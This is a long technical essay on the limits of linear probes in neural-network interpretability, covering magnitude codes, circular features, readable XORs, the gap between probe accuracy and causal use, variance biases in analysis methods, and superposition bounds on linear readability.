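The evidence for a nonlinear code is that the method in the last row succeeded on the small networks, where both linear methods failed. Its success alone does not prove that a network uses such a code, since it also works on large networks that have a linear subspace for every position. The size of the state does not explain the linear search's failure, because that search succeeded on small networks trained without receiving their own outputs back. When Csordás and colleagues kept the scale from shrinking exponentially with position, accuracy on the 64-number network fell from 87% to 21%.

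Lack of space is a likely cause. Thirty symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions, and the small state has only 64 dimensions. With a magnitude code, the network needs only 30 directions, used at different scales. This resembles the scheme for packing two numbers into one, which Elhage and colleagues doubted is common because unpacking the numbers takes so much computation. A recurrent network avoids much of that computation because it unpacks one token per step, in the order it has to output them anyway.

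Csordás and colleagues trained a linear probe and an ordinary nonlinear probe to decode the whole sequence at once from the network's 64-number state, and both failed. Recurrent probes succeeded only if they received their earlier answers as input, which let them remove each token from the state in turn, as the network does. A probe designed around the magnitude code was right about 98% of the time. This example involves later time steps rather than later layers, but a linear probe misses the later tokens for a similar reason.

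It is unclear how far the result extends. The code suits a task that needs its items in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues doubt that it could serve as general storage. It was the only solution they found in the small networks, while the larger ones had linear subspaces. They did not test transformers, but they note that large language models also have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream, so similar pressure may exist there. This is a reason to look for such codes in language models, but it is not yet evidence that they exist there.

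Some of the division networks of Saurez and colleagues, which had a nonlinear output stage, also used a code whose classes have the same average, without being deliberately designed to. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that a linear readout cannot use such a code, so a network with a linear output stage has to turn it back into a linear form first.

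### Days of the week are a different case

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists several other counterexamples. Days and months form circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Numbers in two-digit addition form spirals in three language models, and so do the elements of the periodic table in a version of Llama 3. The survey also lists codes based on affinity to centroids, or central points, in an image model and in GPT-2 Large. These cases count against the strong hypothesis, but a feature is not hidden from a linear probe just because it forms a circle and so takes up two dimensions.

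Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied the circles in detail in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. If the days are numbered d = 0 to 6, the model places each one near the point (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)) in some plane. A linear probe whose weights point from the center toward Wednesday scores 1 for Wednesday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday exactly. Every other day has such a probe too. Telling which of the seven days it is takes two linear readings.

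The plane limits what a linear probe can read from it. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so the probe can pick out only days or months that are next to each other. It can pick out the weekend, but not the months with 31 days, because February separates January from March and April separates March from May. A linear probe could detect whether a month has 31 days only if the network stored that property outside the plane.

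Some models use the circles to answer questions. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 such questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. The researchers then moved the model's activations for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer's activations from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has circles but got only 8 of the 49 day questions right.

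Linear tools can find the circle, since the researchers found its plane by fitting a linear map from the activations to the cosine and sine of the day. They describe their features as linear because the features lie in a small linear subspace, and as nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of research notes, makes the same distinction. Chris Olah withdraws the earlier definition that equated a linear feature with a single direction. He now considers it essential that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. A circle of days can meet both conditions if each day is a ray from the center, and someone who probes for one predefined property is then still looking for a direction.

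BlueDot's code fails the second condition, because doubling q from 1 to 2 turns a text that mentions a country into one that does not, rather than making the country more strongly present. Similarly, in the small recurrent networks, changing the scale moves a token to a different position in the sequence. These codes are therefore much stronger evidence against relying on linear probes than the circles are, although surveys often list them together. The spirals seem closer to the circles, since a few coordinates, each readable by a linear probe, can often describe a spiral.

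### Finding a code that a linear probe misses

The most common sign that a linear probe has missed a feature is that a nonlinear probe at the same layer reads it more accurately. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calls this difference in accuracy the probe gap, and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. The gap for country at layer L was about 50 percentage points. This method would have found nothing in the small recurrent networks, because the ordinary nonlinear probe failed too. Csordás and colleagues discovered the magnitude code by inspecting the gates after two linear hypotheses had failed.

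A gap between linear and nonlinear probe accuracy is also weak evidence about the shape of the code, and if the nonlinear probe is flexible enough, the gap may come from what the probe can compute. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) therefore argues that the main question is which kinds of nonlinear probe to allow. It notes that probes for grammatical structure already use a quadratic geometry, because they measure distances between words. Quadratic probes are a natural next step after linear ones. They can detect both magnitude and XOR codes, and their eigenvalues show which directions matter.

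All these comparisons need a label, so they can find only features that someone has thought to test. Engels and colleagues searched without labels, using sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Describing a circle takes many similar directions, so they grouped directions that pointed nearly the same way. They then checked whether each group formed a shape that could not be split into simpler, independent features. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes and could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

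The same search would probably miss a code like BlueDot's. A dictionary might well contain a direction for food that is active at strength 1 when a country is present and at strength 2 when a country is absent. Someone who looked only at which texts activate that direction would label it "food" and have no reason to check what its strength represents.

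## The case that probe accuracy does not show what a network computes

In BlueDot's puzzle network, a linear probe performed at chance on a feature the network was using. A probe can also read a feature accurately when no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe meant to detect a word's part of speech may instead respond to how common the word is, because the two are correlated.

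According to the third position, how easily a probe reads a feature therefore does not show how much the network uses it. The network may not use some features that a probe reads easily, while others that are important to its computation are so faint in the activations that common methods of analysis overlook them.

### Readable XORs with no evident use

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that a language model with linear directions for two features may also have one for their XOR, even if it has no obvious reason to use the XOR. In early 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks set out to refute this. He thought it very unlikely, because a model has to do extra nonlinear computation before a linear probe can detect an XOR.

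Marks used true and false statements about the locations of cities, and their negations, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Each statement then had three yes/no features: whether it begins with "Alice" (has_alice), whether it contains "not" (has_not) and whether it is true. The table shows how the first two combine.

| Statement | has_alice | has_not | has_alice XOR has_not |
|---|---|---|---|
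| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | yes | no |

Marks recorded the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, on the period that ends each statement, and fitted linear probes to 80% of the data. On the remaining 20%, the probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The result also held when the name came at the end, and when random text was followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". There is no obvious reason for a model to compute whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" had appeared. Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

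As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Linear probes could still detect has_alice and has_not, but the probe for their XOR was at most 75% accurate, which a probe can achieve without any XOR signal. So a linear probe's ability to detect the XOR in the original model seems to depend on what the model learned.

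Some of the shuffled model's scores were well below 50%, which should not happen with independent test data. Marks conceded that his split was flawed. Suppose that statements about India are true exactly half the time in the full dataset. If the training set gets more of the true ones, the test set must get more of the false ones, and a probe that has learned to label statements about India as true will do worse than chance on them. This flaw lowers test scores, so it can't explain the near-perfect ones, but it makes the comparison with the shuffled model less reliable. Marks later repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to address the problem.

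Another researcher tried a similar experiment on a different model, with 100,000 Amazon reviews. Linear probes detected the name and the sentiment of the review with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most about 75% on their XOR, which is no better than the baseline for a probe with no XOR signal. I think this is closer to a failed replication than a weak success, although the researcher had low confidence in the result.

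### Why four points are easy to separate

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 helps explain why a readable XOR is less surprising than it sounds. It counts how many of the possible yes/no labelings of N points a linear probe can reproduce. If the points lie in d dimensions in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, the number for a probe with a bias is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

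where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

Two yes/no features have four combinations, and four points have 16 possible labelings. In two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labelings that a linear probe can reproduce. When the points are the corners of a square, the two it cannot reproduce are XOR and its opposite. In three dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so a linear probe can reproduce every labeling, including XOR.

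The four points can represent the average activations in the residual stream for the four combinations of has_alice and has_not. If the model simply adds one vector for has_alice and another for has_not, the four averages form a parallelogram, and no linear probe can read XOR from them. But if the average for "both" is slightly off the plane of the other three, a linear probe can separate the averages by XOR. LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so the average could be off the plane in a great many directions.

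Individual statements are scattered around the averages, so they are much harder to separate than the averages themselves. The probe works well only if the displacement from the plane is large compared with the scatter in that direction. Cover's theorem therefore makes a weak XOR signal unsurprising, but it does not by itself explain near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements.

Marks's first experiment had about 2,400 training statements, fewer than the number of activation dimensions. By the same theorem, a linear probe could fit any labeling of those statements, even a random one, if their activations were in general position.

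### Deliberate computation or by-product

One explanation for the readable XORs is that the model computes them because they are useful. Shah pointed out that it is hard to know what helps a model predict the next token, and that an XOR with "not" may be what it needs to handle negation. The XOR of "is true" and "contains not" is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without the "not". Marks accepted this explanation for "not", but thought it couldn't explain the XOR of "true" and "banana".

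A variant of this explanation is that early layers compute many combinations in case later layers use them. This predicts that the XORs should become rarer when a model is trained to be sparse or compressed into a smaller one, and that deleting the XORs should make the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. I think testing these predictions would be more informative than finding another accurate XOR probe.

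The other main explanation is that XORs are a by-product of other computations. A model may write "Alice" into the stream slightly differently when the sentence contains "not", perhaps because the same attention heads carry both pieces of information and must divide limited attention between them. Let d₀ be the average difference between Alice and Bob statements without "not", and d₁ the same difference with "not". Once the statements with and without "not" are each centered on their own average, a linear probe with weights w can separate the Alice and Bob averages by XOR if w·d₀ is positive and w·d₁ is negative. Such weights exist unless d₀ and d₁ point in the same direction.

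Marks subtracted those averages in one experiment. Linear probes could then no longer read has_not, but they could still read its XOR with has_alice. The difference between Alice and Bob must therefore have pointed in different directions in the two groups, as the by-product explanation predicts. But the same would be true if the network computed the XOR rather than producing it as a by-product, so the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

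Marks gave the most weight to another by-product explanation. A model may compute many useful features that each correlate weakly with the AND of two other features, and a probe could add up these weak signals to recover the AND and then the XOR. But he was uneasy about this explanation too, since it's unclear why the signals would add up to a nearly perfect probe for such arbitrary pairs.

A third possibility is that a large network applies so many nonlinear functions that some direction may match the XOR by chance. The shuffled model is evidence against this. Fabien Roger tested the idea further by passing random vectors through ten untrained ReLU blocks. The XOR of two inputs was not readable when each input appeared once, but became readable when the vector contained many copies of each. Language models do store information redundantly, though perhaps not enough to produce this effect.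 Proofs also show that layers of random units can compute a great many ANDs at once.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, provides a clear example of a by-product in a trained network. Newgas trained a layer of ReLU units so that a linear readout could recover the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, only a few of which were active at a time. With 1,000 units for 4,950 pairs, the network spread each computation over all its units. For any pair of inputs, the units fall into four groups according to whether their weight on each input is positive or negative. If we ignore interference from the other inputs, typical outputs are:

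| a | b | Both positive (A) | Positive on a only (B₁) | Positive on b only (B₂) | Both negative (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AND of a and b is 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂). The same outputs also give XOR, as 2A + 8B₁ + 8B₂ − 8C − 0.5, although the network was trained only on ANDs. In this simplified version, the smallest weights that recover XOR are about twice as large as the smallest weights that recover a alone. A probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to favor a over XOR.

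I suspect that most of the arbitrary XORs are by-products, and that models compute a few because they are useful, such as those involving negation. Shah also expected both explanations to be partly true. None of these experiments changed the XOR direction and checked whether the model's output changed, so they don't show whether the model uses any of the XORs.

### Why the strength of a feature matters

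If models represented arbitrary XORs as strongly as the original features, linear probes should generalize very badly. Suppose a feature a is either +1 or −1, and the model stores it with strength s along one direction. The model also stores the XOR of a and another feature b, with strength t along a perpendicular direction. If b is always false in the training data, the XOR always equals a. A probe trained to detect a will then use both directions, with weights proportional to s and t, and its score will be proportional to (s² + t²) × a.

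Now suppose b is always true in the new data. The XOR is then the opposite of a, and the score becomes (s² − t²) × a. If s and t are equal, the score is always zero and the probe is useless. But if the original feature is twice as strong as the XOR, the score shrinks only from 5t² to 3t², and the probe still classifies every input correctly.

In practice, linear probes often generalize reasonably well. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, although it transferred less well to negated statements. The XOR of has_alice and has_not also seemed weaker than either feature alone. When Marks ordered the directions in the activations by how much the activations varied along them, has_not appeared along the first and has_alice along the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward.

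Shah suggested that XORs of three or more features would be weaker still. This matters for how many features a model holds, since 100 features have 4,950 pairs but about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. It also means that measuring a feature's strength, as well as whether a probe can read it, may allow researchers to discard many of the by-products. However, other experiments show that strength is a poor guide to whether the network uses a feature.

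### Testing whether a network uses what a probe reads

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing what the probe reads and seeing whether the output changes. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the directions that carry a feature, removed them, and measured how much worse the model performed. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this as an estimate of the feature's causal contribution. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a feature need not correlate with how much the model depends on that feature.

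Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the fitting method can produce accurate probes that point in directions the network doesn't use. They studied probes that predict a number, such as a birth year, rather than a yes/no answer. Take the directions in which the activations vary independently of each other. Along each one, the probe's weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between the activations and the target, σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty on large weights. With λ = 0, the probe is unregularized.

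In any finite sample, a direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it. If the activations hardly vary in that direction, the probe divides this covariance by an even smaller variance. The table compares made-up activations for an informative direction and an irrelevant, low-variance one, assuming 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Correlation with the target | Weight with no penalty | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
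|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant | 0.01 | about 0.01, by chance | about 1.1 | about 0.0001 |

Without a penalty, the probe gives the irrelevant direction more than 20 times the weight of the informative one. The irrelevant direction typically changes the prediction by only about 0.01, so it barely reduces accuracy, but the probe points almost entirely along it.

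Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B. They probed for the birth years of people born in the 20th century, then replaced the activation along the probe's direction with its value for a different person. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade of birth should have moved toward the other person's. The average squared error relative to the other person's decade was 13.7 with an unregularized probe, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with the best regularized probe and 6.4 with a direction optimized for the intervention. So the model used its representation of birth year, but not the direction that best fit the data.

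A test on held-out people would have caught this problem, because the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the regularized probe's stayed near 0.28. But held-out data did not reveal the problem in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. The unregularized probe had about a tenth of the regularized probe's error even on held-out sequences, yet interventions along its direction had almost no effect. These interventions were tiny because they keep activations within a natural range, and activations vary little along that direction. I take the result to show that the network doesn't respond to variation of the size that the probe reads, and whether it uses the signal depends on that response.

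Regularization is only a partial solution. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by testing interventions, and even their best probes only partly controlled the output. Their theory also doesn't cover the logistic probes that most researchers use for yes/no features.

A probe can also mix directions the network uses with others it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

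They then removed groups of features. Removing features in both rankings changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the size of the group. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast was smaller in a held-out test, where the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, respectively. Some contrast is also expected, because the shared features were selected for their effect on the answer. Still, removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's reading the most, so that reading is a poor guide to the model's behavior.

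Part of the mismatch came from looking only at the probe's weights. A feature can have a large weight but rarely be active, and so contribute little to the probe's score. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, removing the top 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, up from 6.1% with weights alone. *Much Easier Said Than Done* found that, in four image classifiers, the units that linear probes identify as important were only weakly related to those whose removal hurts performance. A unit's selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better.

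Probes and interventions also agree more in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear map could recover a word's parent category and whether changing that representation changed the model's predictions. Two Llama models did relatively well on both tests, but in Qwen3 14B the map was often reasonably accurate while the intervention had only a weak effect. Probe accuracy is best used to find candidates for intervention. In Othello-GPT, intervening on the probed representation did change the model's predictions, and researchers can sometimes also trace the circuit that writes or reads a probe's direction.

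### Features that a network computes but represents faintly

The evidence so far concerns probe results that overstate a feature's importance to the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied cases where they understate it. They trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 yes/no inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were "yes", which extends XOR to four inputs. The networks reported both perfectly on held-out data.

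Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in activations in the last layer before the output they could predict from each feature. The easy feature accounted for over half, but the hard one for only about 5%. The network used the two in the same way, since it had to output each through a linear unit, so the size of a feature's representation is weak evidence of its importance.

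Learning order explains part of the gap. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its share of the variation kept growing while they learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations, and the variation is spread across them. To account for this, the researchers measured how much of the variation they could predict from the full pattern of the four inputs instead of from the hard feature alone. This did not close the gap when the network learned both features together, but when it learned the hard feature first, the gap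 disappeared and sometimes slightly reversed.

Other irrelevant details had similar effects. Features present in only 10% of the training data accounted for less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%, and features that transformers had to report earlier in their output generally accounted for more. Networks do not always favor simple features, however. In one image experiment, ordinary convolutional networks represented color most strongly, while residual networks favored shape, even though both learned color first. Small networks trained with a common optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also ended up slightly favoring hard features.

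The hard feature was weakly represented but still affected the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between activations with and without the feature, then added or subtracted this vector. This could change the network's output for the hard feature on every input without changing its output for the easy one. It took a smaller shift in the activations than for the easy feature, as expected if the hard feature's two classes lie closer together.

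Similar evidence comes from Llama-2-7B. The direction that Emneby and colleagues found most effective among their regularized probes had about 1/6,700 of the variance of the direction in which the activations varied most. A researcher who looked only at the directions with the most variance would have missed it.

Linear probes can still detect the hard feature despite this result. The network's own output layer reads the feature linearly, so a linear probe in the same place can too. A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the two classes are relative to the noise between them, not on their share of the total variation. A feature with less variance does take more data to locate. If the noise is equal in every direction, a feature with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as many examples to locate equally well.

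But a regularization penalty suppresses low-variance directions that the network uses, along with those that correlate with the target by chance. If the target also correlates with a stronger feature, the penalty will push the probe toward that one. Even without this problem, when Lampinen and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on network activations, both kinds relied more on the easy feature when the two features predicted the label strongly and equally well. A researcher who wants to find a low-variance feature therefore needs training data in which it isn't correlated with an easier one.

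### Analyses that mistake variance for importance

The problem is more serious for methods that don't start from a label. The follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), explains how three common methods can mislead researchers who study artificial networks or brains.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. In the small network, the first two components separate inputs cleanly by the easy feature but barely reflect the hard one. In the 2024 experiments, keeping only these two components left the network's output perfectly accurate on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, and improving on chance took at least four. An analyst who looked only at the first two could easily conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

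Regression has the same weakness when researchers use it to predict one system's activations from another's. A comparison system with only the easy feature could account for over half of the variation in the small network, and one with only the hard feature for about 5%. The first would look like a much better model of the network, even though each system performs one of the network's two tasks.

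Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by measuring how different each system's activations are for every pair of inputs, then checking whether the same pairs are similar in both systems. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs.

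These methods do find a feature that affects the network's output, the easy one, but their results don't justify concluding that they have found everything important. Ignoring variance would not fix this, because at most two directions in the small network's last layer can affect its two outputs, and an analysis that ignored variance would give all the irrelevant directions just as much weight. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because they are trained to reconstruct the activations as closely as possible, and capturing a faint feature improves the reconstruction only slightly.

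Interventions don't fully solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with one of these methods. A strong intervention may also overwhelm other mechanisms that contribute to the same behavior, making the one under study look like the only one. They recommend describing the system's behavior as completely as possible and then checking which parts the known features don't explain. In the small network, this check would quickly show that nothing in the first two components explains its answers about the hard feature. The check is much harder for a language model, because nobody can list everything it does.

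### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a system computes with features that no simple probe can read. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which anyone with the key can decrypt to get the value that the ordinary calculation would have produced at that step.

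A much simpler scheme shows how this is possible for XOR. Two random bits, k and m, serve as keys, and the computer stores a XOR k and b XOR m in place of the bits a and b. The XOR of the two stored bits is (a XOR b) XOR (k XOR m), which is a XOR b encrypted with the key k XOR m. The computer has calculated the right answer without having a or b in readable form. A probe that sees only the stored bits performs at chance on a, b and their XOR, however flexible it is, because the random keys make each stored bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever a and b are. If the keys are also among the activations, a nonlinear probe can recover all three, but a linear one still can't.

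Fully homomorphic encryption extends this from XOR to arbitrary calculations, which shows that a system can compute with features without holding them in a readable form. It is very weak evidence about what trained networks do, because people designed these schemes to hide information, and they are too slow for many practical purposes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the extra computation these schemes require may help push learned systems toward simpler formats. A network that computed on encrypted features would have to decrypt its answer before a linear output layer, so a linear probe there could read the answer, but not necessarily the steps that led to it.

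## Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

A feature stored along a direction can still be hard for a linear probe to read. If a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions holds a million features, each along its own direction, many of those directions must overlap, so a probe for one feature also picks up others. The case for linear probes relies on a weighted sum being able to read any feature stored along a direction. When features overlap, whether it can do so depends on how many are active at once and on what the probe has to get right.

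### Two claims in one hypothesis

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is about storage. It is the sum of feature directions that Elhage and colleagues described, here with values zⱼ and directions aⱼ for m features:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

or x = Az for short. The second claim, linear accessibility, is about reading. It holds if every feature i has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x is within a small error ε of zᵢ. Substituting the sum for x gives

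bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

The first term is the signal, so bᵢ·aᵢ should be close to 1. The rest is interference.

Interference depends on how much a probe overlaps with the other features' directions, so two features can be read without interference even if their own directions overlap a good deal. For example, suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, while (0, 1.25) gives 0 for cat and 1 for happy. But if a third feature has its own direction in the same plane, any probe for cat will also pick up happy or the third feature, because no nonzero vector in the plane is perpendicular to both of their directions.

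A feature's probe vector can also point in a very different direction from the feature itself. Garg and colleagues construct a case where the two are almost perpendicular for every feature, by adding one vector to all the feature directions and another to all the probes. This is another reason, besides the low-variance directions that Emneby and colleagues found, that an accurate probe may be a poor guide to where to intervene. The effect disappears if all the vectors have length about 1.

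### What linear reading costs

Suppose that at most k of the m features are active on any input. About k log(m/k) dimensions are then enough for a nonlinear decoder, by a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder computes the feature values with the smallest total magnitude among those that reproduce x exactly. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that about k² log m are enough. These bounds omit constant factors.

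The sufficient number of dimensions, d, comes from choosing feature directions at random and using each feature's own direction as its probe. If every overlap between directions is below ε/k, the total interference from k active features is at most ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so getting them below ε/k requires d to grow in proportion to k². Because d grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, the stream can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions and keep them linearly readable.

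To show how large d must be, Garg and colleagues put the products bᵢ·aⱼ in an m × m matrix, whose rank can't exceed d. A matrix with values near 1 on its diagonal and tiny values everywhere else must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then shows that some probe has more than ε/k of interference from each of at least 2k features. At least k of these features shift the probe's reading in the same direction, and an input with exactly k of those active gives an error above ε.

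The same lower bound holds for yes/no features when the probe's output only has to be on the right side of a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. A single unit in the next layer therefore has the same limit as a linear probe, and a network has to combine several units to do better.

### What a factor of 13 implies

The ratio of the two formulas is k/log k, which is about 13 for 50 active features. With a million features in total, the formulas give about 500 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and 6,300 for linear decoding. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for 100 active features and get about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. They point out that a typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear decoding but far too few for linear decoding.

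Linear probes on such a model could still work. One reason is that the ratio of 13 leaves out constants, and switching from natural logarithms to base 2 is enough to lower it to 9.

More importantly, the lower bound requires every probe to work on every possible combination of k features, and typical combinations are much easier. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the typical interference as about √(k/d). For 50 active features of strength 1 along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.11. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between "absent" and "present", is 4.5 standard deviations from each, so the probe is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

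Interference with the same probe is worst when the active features are the 50, out of a million, whose directions overlap with it most. Their interference adds up to about 3.2, compared with a signal of 1. Keeping this worst-case interference below 0.5 with random directions would take about 170,000 dimensions. So a linear probe can be almost perfect in practice on a stream with far too few dimensions for the worst-case guarantee.

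*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any one fixed set of active features, about k log m dimensions are enough for linear reading with high probability, so the quadratic requirement no longer applies.

Assuming random directions may make reading features linearly look easier than it is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that toy models sometimes give correlated features overlapping directions. Features that occur together would then interfere with each other, so combinations that interfere would be more common than expected by chance.

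### Estimating a value and detecting a feature

Whether a linear probe fails can also depend on how it is scored. Shi and colleagues give an example with two binary features stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently active with probability p. The best linear estimate of f₁ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. ReLU(h) explains 99% of the variance when p is 1%, because ReLU removes the negative values that f₂ causes.

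By that measure, the linear probe fails badly. But checking whether h is above 0.5 is enough to detect whether f₁ is active. This check is wrong only when both features are active, which happens on one input in 10,000, and the AUC is about 0.995. A regression probe can thus do badly on the same activations where a classification probe does well. The 50% limit is a reason to distrust linear estimates of a feature's strength, but not detection of rare features.

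### New combinations of features

A real probe learns its weights from examples, which contain only some of the possible combinations of features. For example, three yes/no features might have directions that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with two features active at a time. A probe for feature 1 trains on the first two rows below.

| Active features | Position in the plane | Score of the fitted probe |
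|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1.5 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0.5, −0.87) | 0 |

The fitted probe points along the line between the two training positions. The new combination lies exactly on the probe's decision boundary, so the probe can't classify it. A probe that used only the first coordinate would have classified all three cases correctly, but nothing in the training data favored it. If feature values can't be negative, a sparse decoder given the three directions can classify the new combination, because features 1 and 3 are the only set of at most two features that can produce its position.

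Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this at a larger scale. They generated up to 10,000 features, usually with ten active at a time at random strengths between 0 and 1, and mixed them linearly into fewer dimensions. The probe had to predict whether the strength of feature 1 was above 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with features from one half of the list in training, and only with features from the other half in the test.

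They compared linear probes with a method that solves a new optimization problem for each input. It starts with all feature values at zero, adjusts them to reduce the error in reconstructing the activations, and shrinks them all slightly toward zero. It repeats the adjustment and shrinking a hundred times or more, which leaves a short list of active features. Given the true directions, this method was about 97% accurate on new combinations of features at every size tested. When it had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. In a run with 100 features in 47 dimensions, it reached 88% and the probe reached 68%.

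This test is harder than ordinary detection. Feature 1 is active in every test input, and the probe has to judge whether its strength is above or below the middle of its range, so even slight interference can change the answer. The accuracy figures also don't show whether a probe failed because no good linear probe exists or because the training data didn't lead to one. On new combinations of 10,000 features, a linear regression trained on the true feature values had an AUC of about 0.93 for feature 1, so much of the information was still linearly readable.

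Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear probes on the raw activations. They also produce a short list of active features, but they use a fixed encoder that makes a single pass. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain the failure differently in two versions of their paper. The abstract in the conference proceedings attributes it to the encoder and reports that solving for the active features separately for each input helps substantially, even with the autoencoder's own directions. The updated full text attributes it to the learned directions. In that version, replacing the encoder while keeping the directions did not close the gap, and with 5,000 features the directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. The test behind the second explanation is more direct because it changes one component at a time.

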